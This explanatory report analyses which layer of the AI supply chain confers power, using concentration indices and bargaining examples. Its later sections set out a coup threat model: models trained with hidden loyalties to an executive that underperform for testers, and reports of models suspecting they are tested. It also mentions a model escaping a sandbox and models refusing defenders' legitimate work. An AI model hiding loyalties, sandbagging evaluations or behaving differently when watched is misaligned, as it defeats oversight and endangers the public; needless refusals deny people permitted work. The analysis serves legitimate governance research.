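# Which layer of the AI stack confers power: model developers, compute providers or deployers

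## What are the layers, and what would decisive power mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots are produced by a long supply chain. Refiners supply minerals, toolmakers build the machines that print circuits, and chip companies use those machines to make processors. Data-centre owners buy the processors and rent out computing time. Developers use that time to train models, which businesses, governments and consumer platforms put to use. This chain is called the AI stack, and each stage is a layer. Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, counts four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also includes electricity and refined minerals, because chips and data centres depend on both.

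People who fear that AI will concentrate power disagree about which layer of the stack would hold it. Some think it would be the companies that train the strongest models, others the owners of chips and data centres, and others whoever controls the products and institutions through which people encounter the models. The disagreement matters for policy because regulating developers or breaking up cloud companies would achieve little if the power lay in another layer. Governments complicate all three positions, since at every layer some government can give the companies orders.

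### From a phone to a lithography machine

Suppose a woman in Utrecht asks her insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer has not trained its own model. It pays OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, for access to one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The insurer is a deployer, meaning a platform, firm or government that puts a model to use or controls how it reaches users. It is also the operator, the deployer that sets the model's instructions, tools and permissions in this use. Apple or Google is a deployer too, because it decides through its app store whether the insurer's app can reach her phone. The insurer is subject to Dutch and European Union (EU) law. Apple and Google are subject to the laws of the United States, where they are based, and to EU law for what they do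 in Europe.

The question then goes from the insurer to OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in July 2026, names the outside companies that handle data for its API and business products. Cloudflare, an American network company, carries traffic through the data centre closest to the user. Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Cerebras supply the cloud infrastructure, and the host is whichever of them runs the computers that execute the model. The list gives the Netherlands as a location for Microsoft, Oracle and Google, so the question may never leave the country. Even if Dutch authorities have jurisdiction over the data centre, the United States has authority over the company running it and over OpenAI.

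Hosts are one kind of compute provider, a term that covers both the organisations that make AI chips and those that rent out the data centres holding them. The largest data-centre owners are called hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, by some counts, Oracle.

OpenAI developed the model that runs on the host's machines. A model developer trains a model and decides how to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that do much to determine its output. The first stage, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, called post-training, developers can shape much of the model's behaviour by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Running the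 finished model, for example to answer the question about the pipe, is called inference.

Inference for one user needs far less hardware than training did, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without asking its developer. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and sells access. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

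The host's chips are most likely from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs processors and has other companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. The Taiwanese government has authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The United States has authority over Nvidia's foreign sales through export controls, rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or places. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which collects thousands of business relationships from public documents, includes a plan by the Chinese company ByteDance to buy about $14 billion worth of Nvidia chips in 2026. The purchase depended on whether Nvidia would be allowed to sell one of its processors in China.

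TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon using light of very short wavelength. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them. The Dutch government announced restrictions on exports of ASML's machines in 2023 and later widened them. AP's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* reports that observers see the measures as part of an American policy to keep such technology from China. The Dutch government has also gone further than export controls, briefly seizing control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). The supply chain also depends on minerals such as gallium, over which China's government has the most influence.

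Cen and colleagues point out that a single firm may rent out cloud capacity, train models and distribute applications, which puts it upstream of some companies (supplying what they need) and downstream of others. A full-stack company has chips, cloud, frontier models and consumer distribution. Companies also own stakes in firms in other layers. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 records a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral AI, a French model developer, for a share of about 11 percent. A claim that "compute providers" hold power is therefore about what control of compute allows, and the firm that benefits may well have other sources of strength.

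### The power to stop and the power to direct

Leverage is the ability to make another actor change course by granting or withholding something it needs. It is greatest at a chokepoint, a point in the stack where one or a few actors control something others need and cannot quickly replace. This leverage depends little on the input's price. Akimitsu observes that the scarce inputs far up the stack make up only a small share of the final product's cost. If a mineral accounts for 1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling the mineral's price raises the chip's cost by only 1 percent, which would have little effect downstream. But if the mineral becomes unavailable, the factory has to stop production once its stocks run out.

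This kind of leverage rests on the ability to deny others an input, a model or access to users. In the Utrecht example, Microsoft could disconnect the servers, and the woman would get no answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) centres its case for governing AI through hardware on this ability. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, even if only by unplugging the network or power supply, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold once released or leaked.

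The power to direct is the ability to decide what an AI system does, and for whom. The insurer has some of this power because it could instruct the chatbot to recommend the insurer's own repair service in answer to every question about water damage, and never to mention that customers can appeal against a refused claim. The woman might find the chatbot's answer helpful, but she could not tell whose interests had shaped it.

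Bengio and colleagues define control of a system so as to include both adjusting its behaviour and halting it. That works well for an engineer with one machine to look after. In a stack the two abilities often belong to different companies, as they do in the example:

| Layer | Holder | Power to stop | Power to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The insurer | Can close its own chatbot | Sets instructions, tools and permissions |
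| Distribution | Apple or Google | Can remove the app | Can attach conditions to listing the app |
| Model | OpenAI | Can end the insurer's access | Trains the model and sets limits on its use |
| Cloud | Microsoft or another host | Can disconnect the servers | Little, short of tampering |
| Chips | Nvidia and TSMC | Can refuse future deliveries | Very little over any answer |
| Lithography | ASML | Can refuse new machines and servicing | None over any answer |

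A host can have a great deal of the first power and hardly any of the second. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines cloud companies as intermediaries in regulation and considers tools such as verifying customers' identities, keeping records and classifying workloads. These tools help a host or a regulator decide whom to refuse, but they don't let the host choose what the model tells a policyholder about her pipe.

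The developer of an open-weight model is in nearly the opposite position. It directs the model until release through its training choices, which every copy carries, but it cannot recall a copy afterward. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the benefits of such models that users can run them on their own infrastructure and depend less on a few closed providers. The developer's power to direct the model also weakens after release, because users can retrain it and, as Bengio and colleagues note, remove its safeguards more easily than they could with a closed model. A developer that keeps its weights private has both powers as long as the weights stay private and it has somewhere to run them.

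The power to stop a model can sometimes be used to direct it. A host might threaten to cut off a developer's servers unless the developer changes its model's rules. If the developer gives in, the host has directed the model without touching it. Much of the disagreement between the rival camps is about how often such a threat would work.

### Three answers and a complication

Developers have power partly because their training decisions affect every product built on their models at once. A developer also decides alone who gets the strongest version of its model, and could keep it inside the company or use it for its own projects first. But most developers rent at least some of the machines they train on, and a lead in capability gives them power only until rivals catch up.

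Those who favour compute providers start from the physical facts that Sastry and colleagues describe. A developer without chips can neither train a model nor serve it to customers. Akimitsu states the general principle that the only possible supplier of an input also controls whatever cannot be made without it. That principle requires a sole supplier, but OpenAI, once tied to Microsoft's cloud, added Google to a group of suppliers that already included Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). Sastry and colleagues also concede that controls on compute work poorly against small deployments, especially once model weights are in circulation.

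The argument for deployers is that they exercise power over people when they turn a model's output into a decision. For example, an insurer, not the model, pays or refuses a claim. Deployers also have the customers, the records and the legal authority to act, and they may be able to replace a model they dislike. But they can only choose among the models that developers agree to supply, on terms that developers largely write, and their instructions to a model work only within limits set during training.

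States are hard to place beside these three layers because a state can claim authority over developers, compute providers and deployers alike. It can license or forbid their activities, subpoena them or, in the extreme, seize them. One reading is that even the most powerful layer therefore ranks below the state. But the path from Utrecht to Veldhoven ran through companies under American, Dutch and Taiwanese authority, and none of those governments controls all of it. A state may have to work through whichever layer lies within its borders, in which case the layer that confers leverage would help determine which states have it. Political scientists Farrell and Newman, whose work Akimitsu summarises, add that a state with jurisdiction over a network's hubs can gather information from what flows through them as well as deny access. Gathering information this way is a separate advantage, and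 it can make either of the other powers easier to use.

### When is power decisive?

Every company in the example has some leverage over the companies it deals with, which is normal in trade and rarely causes alarm. Decisive power is stronger than that, meaning that its holder prevails when others resist, does so fast enough to matter, and keeps the advantage afterwards.

A threat alone does not decide the outcome, because the threatened party can resist. When a host threatens a developer, the developer looks for another host, and the threatening host risks losing a large customer. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade yields political power when one side can bear a break far better than the other. It is therefore natural to measure how many alternatives exist. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in percent. Four equal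 firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The index measures how the market is divided today, but not who could enter, how long a buyer could hold out, or what a government would do about a refusal to supply.

The layers differ greatly in how quickly their power takes effect. If the company hosting her chatbot cut off service, the woman in Utrecht would notice within seconds, unless another host took over. If ASML stopped shipping machines, her chatbot would still work tomorrow and probably next year, because the chips it runs on and the machines that made them are already in place. The stoppage would instead reduce future chip production. Slow power can still be decisive in a long contest, but it is useless against a developer that needs only a few more months.

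A chokepoint also lasts only until buyers can find a substitute. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 to 2023, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, and OpenAI was still staggering the launch of a model in February 2025 because it had run out of processors. It has since bought capacity from several other companies. An input that takes two years to replace gives its holder roughly two years of leverage, and that period tends to start when the holder uses the leverage, because customers who have been cut off begin to look elsewhere. Akimitsu finds that even the concentration in mineral refining results from where countries built refineries and has little to do with geology, so new investment can shift it. Developers can lose their advantage through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio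 and colleagues say distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models.

A company could meet all three conditions against its suppliers and customers and still fall well short of political domination, which is rule over people who cannot remove or effectively resist the ruler. For example, a dominant host may extract high rents from every developer, but its customers can still vote for a government that regulates it.

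## How concentrated is each layer, and when does that give leverage?

Three companies make all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. They are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the largest has about 57 percent of the market. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

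which is the score Akimitsu reports for this market. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the leader, with a little over half the sales, accounts for more than three-quarters of the score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, here about 2.4.

The US agencies lowered their line for highly concentrated markets to 1,800 in 2023, and according to The Global Legal Post the second Trump administration kept the change. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed a merger illegal only if it took the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The market for chip-design software, which Akimitsu puts at 2,030, is therefore highly concentrated now but would not have been under the older rule.

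### Scores rise towards the raw materials

Specialists in cloud computing, chips and minerals usually measure concentration in different units. Akimitsu measures most of the stack on one scale and finds that concentration rises steeply from the finished product towards the raw materials.

| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
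| Model usage | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 | OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research, 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce, 2025 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML is the only maker |
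| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | US Geological Survey, 2025 estimate |

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working unit. Its score is TSMC's 90 percent share squared. When a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves them out of the sum, so his scores are lower bounds. The omission makes little difference for packaging, because even a single rival with the remaining 10 percent would add only 100 points.

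The figure for model usage is much less reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever company's model they choose. A dozen suppliers shared most of its traffic on the day Akimitsu took his figures, and he warns that this is a snapshot of one platform rather than the whole market. It would not include the woman in Utrecht, whose insurer buys from OpenAI directly, or anyone who types a question into ChatGPT. People who use a router have also chosen to keep switching easy, so their traffic probably makes the market look more open than it is. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, but European insurers and American law firms probably don't use them that heavily.

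Akimitsu also measures this layer by how many frontier models each organisation released, which gives an index of about 490 for 2025. The strongest model counts the same as a middling one, so the index is of little use to someone worried that one developer will pull far ahead of the rest.

The cloud score has a different weakness. It uses revenue shares as a stand-in for installed AI computing power, but that revenue comes from cloud infrastructure in general, including servers that run payrolls and online shops.

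The table also mixes units. Most rows count firms, but the gallium row counts countries, so China would score the same whether it had one refiner or twenty competing ones. Counting countries makes sense for gallium because Chinese exporters need their government's permission to ship it. But counting by country makes models look concentrated too. When frontier models are grouped by the developer's nationality, Akimitsu's index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the latest figure rests on only 23 models. Part of the gap between 1,150 and 9,804 therefore comes from the switch from firms to countries. The rows that count only firms still rise steeply, from 1,410 for cloud to 8,100 for packaging and 10,000 for lithography.

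Within minerals, concentration also increases from reserves to processing. Akimitsu's concentration index for graphite rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt.

Electricity gets no score. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, and the queue holds roughly 2,600 gigawatts of capacity. Developers need power as much as they need chips, but this scarcity gives no firm leverage because no company controls the delay or can offer to remove it in exchange for a favour.

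### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned a combined 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on how many simple operations it can perform per second. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and software.

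Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, the largest of any owner. About three-quarters of Google's total comes from chips it designed itself, whereas the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia.

The concentration index depends on how the five companies divide their 71 percent. If Google has 25 percent and the other four split the remaining 46 equally, the five contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154 points. Even the most uneven split that keeps Google in first place brings their contribution to only about 1,690. The five could own most of the world's AI hardware without the index crossing 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

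A developer looking for a place to train a model has fewer choices than these figures suggest. Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI points out, so its share is not generally for rent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all keep some of their chips for their own AI laboratories and products, and Epoch finds it unclear how much goes to each purpose. The estimate also measures ownership rather than use. Epoch credits computers rented by OpenAI or Anthropic to the cloud company, so two of the largest users of compute barely appear among the owners.

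The estimates draw on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. They leave out chips smuggled into China, and some of the data centres that Epoch assigns to one company have several owners. These limitations are unlikely to reverse the finding that hyperscalers hold most AI compute, but they make changes of a few percentage points between quarters less reliable.

### Google has the most links, and TSMC is furthest upstream

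A concentration index measures each market separately, but much of the stack's structure lies in dealings between markets. To map those dealings, Cen and colleagues started with 36 model developers and ran Google searches on each, month by month from November 2022, for words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". The searches yielded more than 13,000 documents, and the researchers used a language model to extract relationships from them, including which side supplied the other. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations, they had a network of 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. They checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. They could no longer check the sources for four of the other five, and the fifth listed an established relationship as only proposed.

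Google has the most links, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031 and OpenAI with 981. Google leads because it has so many roles. It invests in Anthropic, rents cloud capacity to Meta, offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and has bought data preparation from Scale AI. Cen and colleagues also count DeepMind and Alphabet as Google, which adds to its total.

To find out who is upstream of whom, they use SpringRank, which scores organisations so that suppliers tend to rank above their customers. In a simple chain, the scores follow the chain's order. TSMC scores highest, at 1.60, despite having a small fraction of Google's links, because it supplies many other organisations and, in these documents, seldom buys from them. Google's position is less clear because it both buys and sells at nearly every level.

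A high rank is weak evidence that customers depend on a supplier. Groq, Crusoe and GMI Cloud, all comparatively small sellers of computing power, rank just below TSMC, but their customers could find another seller far more easily than TSMC's could.

The network is densest around model developers because the searches began with them. Most of the documents are in English, the searches used San Francisco as their location, and private contracts are missing, so an indispensable Chinese gallium refiner could be left out. A pilot project also counts as much as a chip order worth billions of dollars. Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI from shares of links, which on the usual scale is 540 for compute and hardware and 360 for models. They expect revenue shares would show more concentration. The low numbers are therefore not evidence of healthy competition, but hardware is more concentrated than models,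 as it is in Akimitsu's ranking.

### The same market share can produce different bargains

As Akimitsu concedes, a high share need not bring power over price, and a small bargaining example shows why.

Suppose a cloud company and a model developer can create 100 units of value by working together. If the talks fail, the cloud company can rent its servers to other customers and earn 50, while the developer can get by on older machines and earn 20. These fallbacks are their outside options. They add up to 70, so the deal is worth 30 more than no deal. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets its outside option plus half of that gain:

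- Cloud company: 50 + 15 = 65
- Developer: 20 + 15 = 35

Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the cloud company receives *x*, it gains *x* − 50 and the developer gains (100 − *x*) − 20, or 80 − *x*. The product (*x* − 50)(80 − *x*) is largest halfway between 50 and 80, at 65.

If the developer now arranges standby capacity with another cloud company, its outside option rises from 20 to 45. Its deal with the first cloud company then adds only 5 to what the two could earn apart, and they split the 100 into 52.5 for the cloud company and 47.5 for the developer. The cloud company gets 12.5 less than before, even though it has kept all its customers and its market share and the HHI haven't changed.

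The host may want something other than money, such as a change in the model's rules. A developer that receives 35 and has a fallback of 20 would accept demands that cost it up to 15. If it receives 47.5 and has a fallback of 45, it would leave once the demands cost more than 2.5. A better fallback therefore weakens the host's power over both the model and the price.

The example favors the developer by assuming that the standby capacity is available at once. If the second cloud company needs six months to deliver and the developer is in the middle of a training run, its fallback during those months may be much closer to 20. The calculation also assumes that both sides have equal patience and knowledge, but a start-up running short of cash may have less of both.

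Sometimes no deal can satisfy both companies. Suppose the cloud company also sells its own model and would gain customers worth 35 if the developer failed. Its outside option rises from 50 to 85. Adding the developer's 20 gives 105, more than the 100 they could create by cooperating, so the cloud company does better by refusing. Economists call this foreclosure. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) defines it as a firm using its power in one market to restrict output in another. In vertical foreclosure, the firm denies its competitors a bottleneck input.

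Rey and Tirole also consider cases in which competitors can bypass the bottleneck. In the example, a bypass would remove the cloud company's reason to refuse. If the developer can survive elsewhere and earn 45, the cloud company no longer gains the 35 by cutting it off. The cloud company's outside option falls to 50, the two outside options total 95, and a deal is profitable again.

### Cheap inputs threaten through lost supply

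Foreclosure by a cloud company involves an expensive input, whereas gallium costs almost nothing compared with the chip that contains it. With cheap inputs like gallium, the threat is lost supply rather than a higher price. By Akimitsu's formula, when an input's price changes slightly, the percentage change in the product's cost equals the percentage change in the price multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 40 percent of the cost, a 10 percent price rise adds 4 percent. If it makes up 0.1 percent, its price could rise to a hundred times the old level and the product's cost would rise by only about 10 percent.

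China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in December 2024, a step widely seen as retaliation for American restrictions on chip technology. Prices outside China rose sharply. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, describes shortages in the United States but also says that companies got round the ban by shipping through third countries. China suspended the ban in November 2025 after the two governments agreed a trade truce. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences and still cannot sell to American military users.

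The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. Those controls covered rare earths as well as gallium, so gallium's contribution is unclear. The controls also did not stop the US Commerce Department from tightening Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres, days before the two presidents met in November 2026.

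Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) presents a theory of how states come to hold levers like this one. In Farrell's summary, the theory starts from the observation that many networks grow unevenly, so that a few nodes end up with far more connections than the rest. Under the theory, a state with jurisdiction over those nodes can deny access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information (the panopticon effect).

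The network that Cen and colleagues map is uneven, which is consistent with the theory. The best-connected 10 percent of companies account for about 80 percent of the relationships among companies. The map also suggests that gathering information and denying access may work best through different companies. Google's many connections would be valuable to a government seeking information, while TSMC's place at the start of many supply chains would be more useful for denying access. Gallium refiners have few visible connections and are useful only for denying access.

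### A checklist for leverage

A high HHI is a reason to look for leverage, and four further questions help establish whether a firm with a large share has any.

1. *What could customers use instead?* Two minerals in Akimitsu's data have almost the same score, 6,241 for cobalt refining and 6,242 for tungsten production, yet their buyers are in very different positions. Batteries that contain no cobalt took more than 55 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2025, up from about 10 percent in 2020. Tungsten has no comparable replacement, and its substitutes only reduce the amount that manufacturers need.

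2. *How long would a replacement take, and can customers hold out until then?* Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the aluminium ore product from which gallium comes, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to existing plants without opening a mine. But Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported that none of the Western projects would reach a useful scale within a year. A buyer with two years of stock could wait for them, and one with two months of stock could not.

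3. *How much does the holder need its customers?* Akimitsu gives one firm about 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the work in AI data centres. That share alone would put the index near 7,400. The firm is Nvidia, and according to Epoch AI its four or five largest customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue in recent years. Refusing one of them would be expensive. China gave up much less when it stopped selling gallium to the United States, since the whole world produced only about 909 tonnes in 2025.

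4. *Who can overrule the holder?* An American cloud company that cut off a competitor could face the US antitrust authorities. The same authorities cannot order a Chinese refinery to export, and they cannot create a second maker of ASML's machines. ASML itself needs the Dutch government's permission for some of its exports, so a customer that ASML wants to serve may still get nothing.

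## What can the developer of the strongest model do that others cannot?

The market for models is the least concentrated in Akimitsu's ranking, and a business that dislikes one developer's terms can usually buy from another. The argument that developers hold power therefore has to rest on what the strongest model can do before competitors match it, and on its developer's freedom to choose who uses it, rather than on market share.

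*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Two of the routes it describes, exclusive access to a model's capabilities and loyalties hidden in a model during training, depend on the developer. A third, in which a head of government replaces officials and soldiers with AI that obeys one person, depends on where governments deploy AI.

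### Exclusive access

The argument starts from AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. No such system existed in 2025, but a company that built one could run many copies of it at once. Forethought estimates that if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain, an AI company could probably run millions or billions of them by 2030, each working day and night.

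If everybody could rent the same AI workforce, plotters and their opponents would keep each other in check. The argument therefore holds only if access is limited, and the three researchers expect it to narrow in two stages. First, fewer companies will be able to afford the largest training runs, which the researchers expect to cost more than a billion dollars each by early 2027. Second, a company whose AI can do AI research may pull away from the rest, and a government may merge the remaining projects into one.

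Staff at AI developers can use versions of a model that have few safety restrictions. As those versions become more dangerous, the company has good reason to let fewer people use them, but a chief executive can insist on an exception. AI may also take over the work for which researchers needed access. Outsiders might not know how strong the model is, because in 2025 no rule required developers to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

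Forethought describes several ways to turn such a model into political power. The group could hack the country's autonomous weapons, if the army relied on them. It could design new weapons and have robots build them in secret. Or it could use conventional means, with better propaganda and legal advice than anyone else. It would not need a large force, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

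A developer with exclusive access to the strongest model gains its advantage by using the model and doesn't need anyone to give in to a threat, whereas a cloud company's leverage depends on the developer giving in.

### Loyalties hidden during training

A model with a hidden loyalty resembles a spy, in that it appears to serve its user while working for someone else. The central scenario in Forethought's study has five steps:

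1. A chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow the executive's instructions.
2. The executive orders them to train the next model so that it secretly serves the executive.
3. That model helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. Governments and armies buy systems built on the later models, which have passed every test.
5. The executive gives an order, and the systems in key posts obey.

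Exclusive access requires a developer to keep its model from others, but a hidden loyalty is useful only if others buy the model. A developer could also combine the two, with a secretly loyal model that does its best work for one person and underperforms for everybody else, including the people testing it.

The researchers concede that the scheme would have been very hard to carry out in 2025. Some experiments had shown that developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and the training took a great deal of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The scheme could become easier if AI systems did the work in place of those colleagues, and an auditor with weaker AI than the developer's might miss the deception. Auditors would also need the training data and the model's internals, which companies may not hand over.

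Testing has already become harder in one respect. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, though the suspicion is not evidence of a hidden loyalty.

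Competition among developers offers some protection, because an army that buys from several suppliers limits the damage one disloyal system can do. But Forethought points out that the suppliers might all use the same developer's AI to design their products, in which case the loyalty of every system would depend on that developer.

### Who would lead the coup, and what has to be true first

Forethought names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely coup leaders. A model with a hidden loyalty would most probably serve an executive at a leading developer. Exclusive access could also go to an executive, but a president or a general could demand it on national security grounds. The case that dangerous power could arise inside a developer is therefore stronger than the case that the developer would keep it.

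Both routes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and on few insiders being able to object. The size of the developer's lead matters more for exclusive access than for hidden loyalties. If three developers had equally strong models, two of them could help defend against the third and use their AI to help audit its products. The researchers say that a single dominant project would make a coup much more likely, but they still see a serious risk with several similar projects. That risk is more plausible for hidden loyalties, which can spread through ordinary sales, than for exclusive access, which depends on outwitting everyone else.

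### What developers held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, five other launch partners and more than 40 further organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code.

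By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 additional members. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides some outside support, counting around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The count doesn't identify the tool that found each flaw, so other models may account for part of the increase. Still, attackers can use unpatched flaws to break into systems, and for a time a few dozen organisations had a tool for finding such flaws that their competitors, and most governments, could not buy.

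OpenAI applied a narrower restriction to its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

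Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra beat its predecessor on this test too and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

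OpenAI released Astra widely but at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, described by Fortune (2026) as a handful of partners, with other defenders to follow. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to expand access soon. Many defenders had already found that leading models refused too much of their legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an earlier model.

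By November Anthropic was selling one model under two names at the same price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. When Fable's safeguards block a request in those fields, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in the company's own test, up from 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. The insurer in Utrecht could use Fable in its chatbot immediately, but its security team would have to apply for Mythos and wait for Anthropic's decision.

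Access under these arrangements is far less exclusive than in the coup scenarios. Hundreds of people at competing organisations can use the restricted models, and the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, among others, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. The restrictions mainly cover hacking and biology, while anyone can ask the public versions for strategic advice. This is close to Forethought's recommendation to give cyber capabilities first to those who protect critical systems and to share strategic ones widely.

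A developer can decide which companies learn of their own weaknesses first, though it may need government approval. Anthropic reports that export controls applied to Mythos 5 earlier in the year, and that it restored access for a set of American organisations only after the US government approved.

The assumption that AI will surpass top experts looks much more plausible for hacking than it did in 2025, although most of the published results come from companies with a product to sell. The evidence is thinner for political strategy, partly because researchers can't score a plan for taking over a government the way they can score a working exploit.

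### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI tracks the gaps between models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch uses the score to compare the leading models with each other and the best open-weight models with the best closed ones.

| Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time each new leading model stayed on top | February 2024 to June 2026 | Median of about seven weeks |
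| Lag of open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Three months |
| Lag of open-weight models | January to May 2026 | Four months, or six on a stricter test |
| Lag of open-weight models in cyber capabilities | October 2026 | Six to seven months |

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led it since, each for less than 100 days, so a developer planning to exploit a lead that short would have to act quickly.

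But Epoch AI counts a change of leader even when both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days in total. Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of the reported changes may not have been real.

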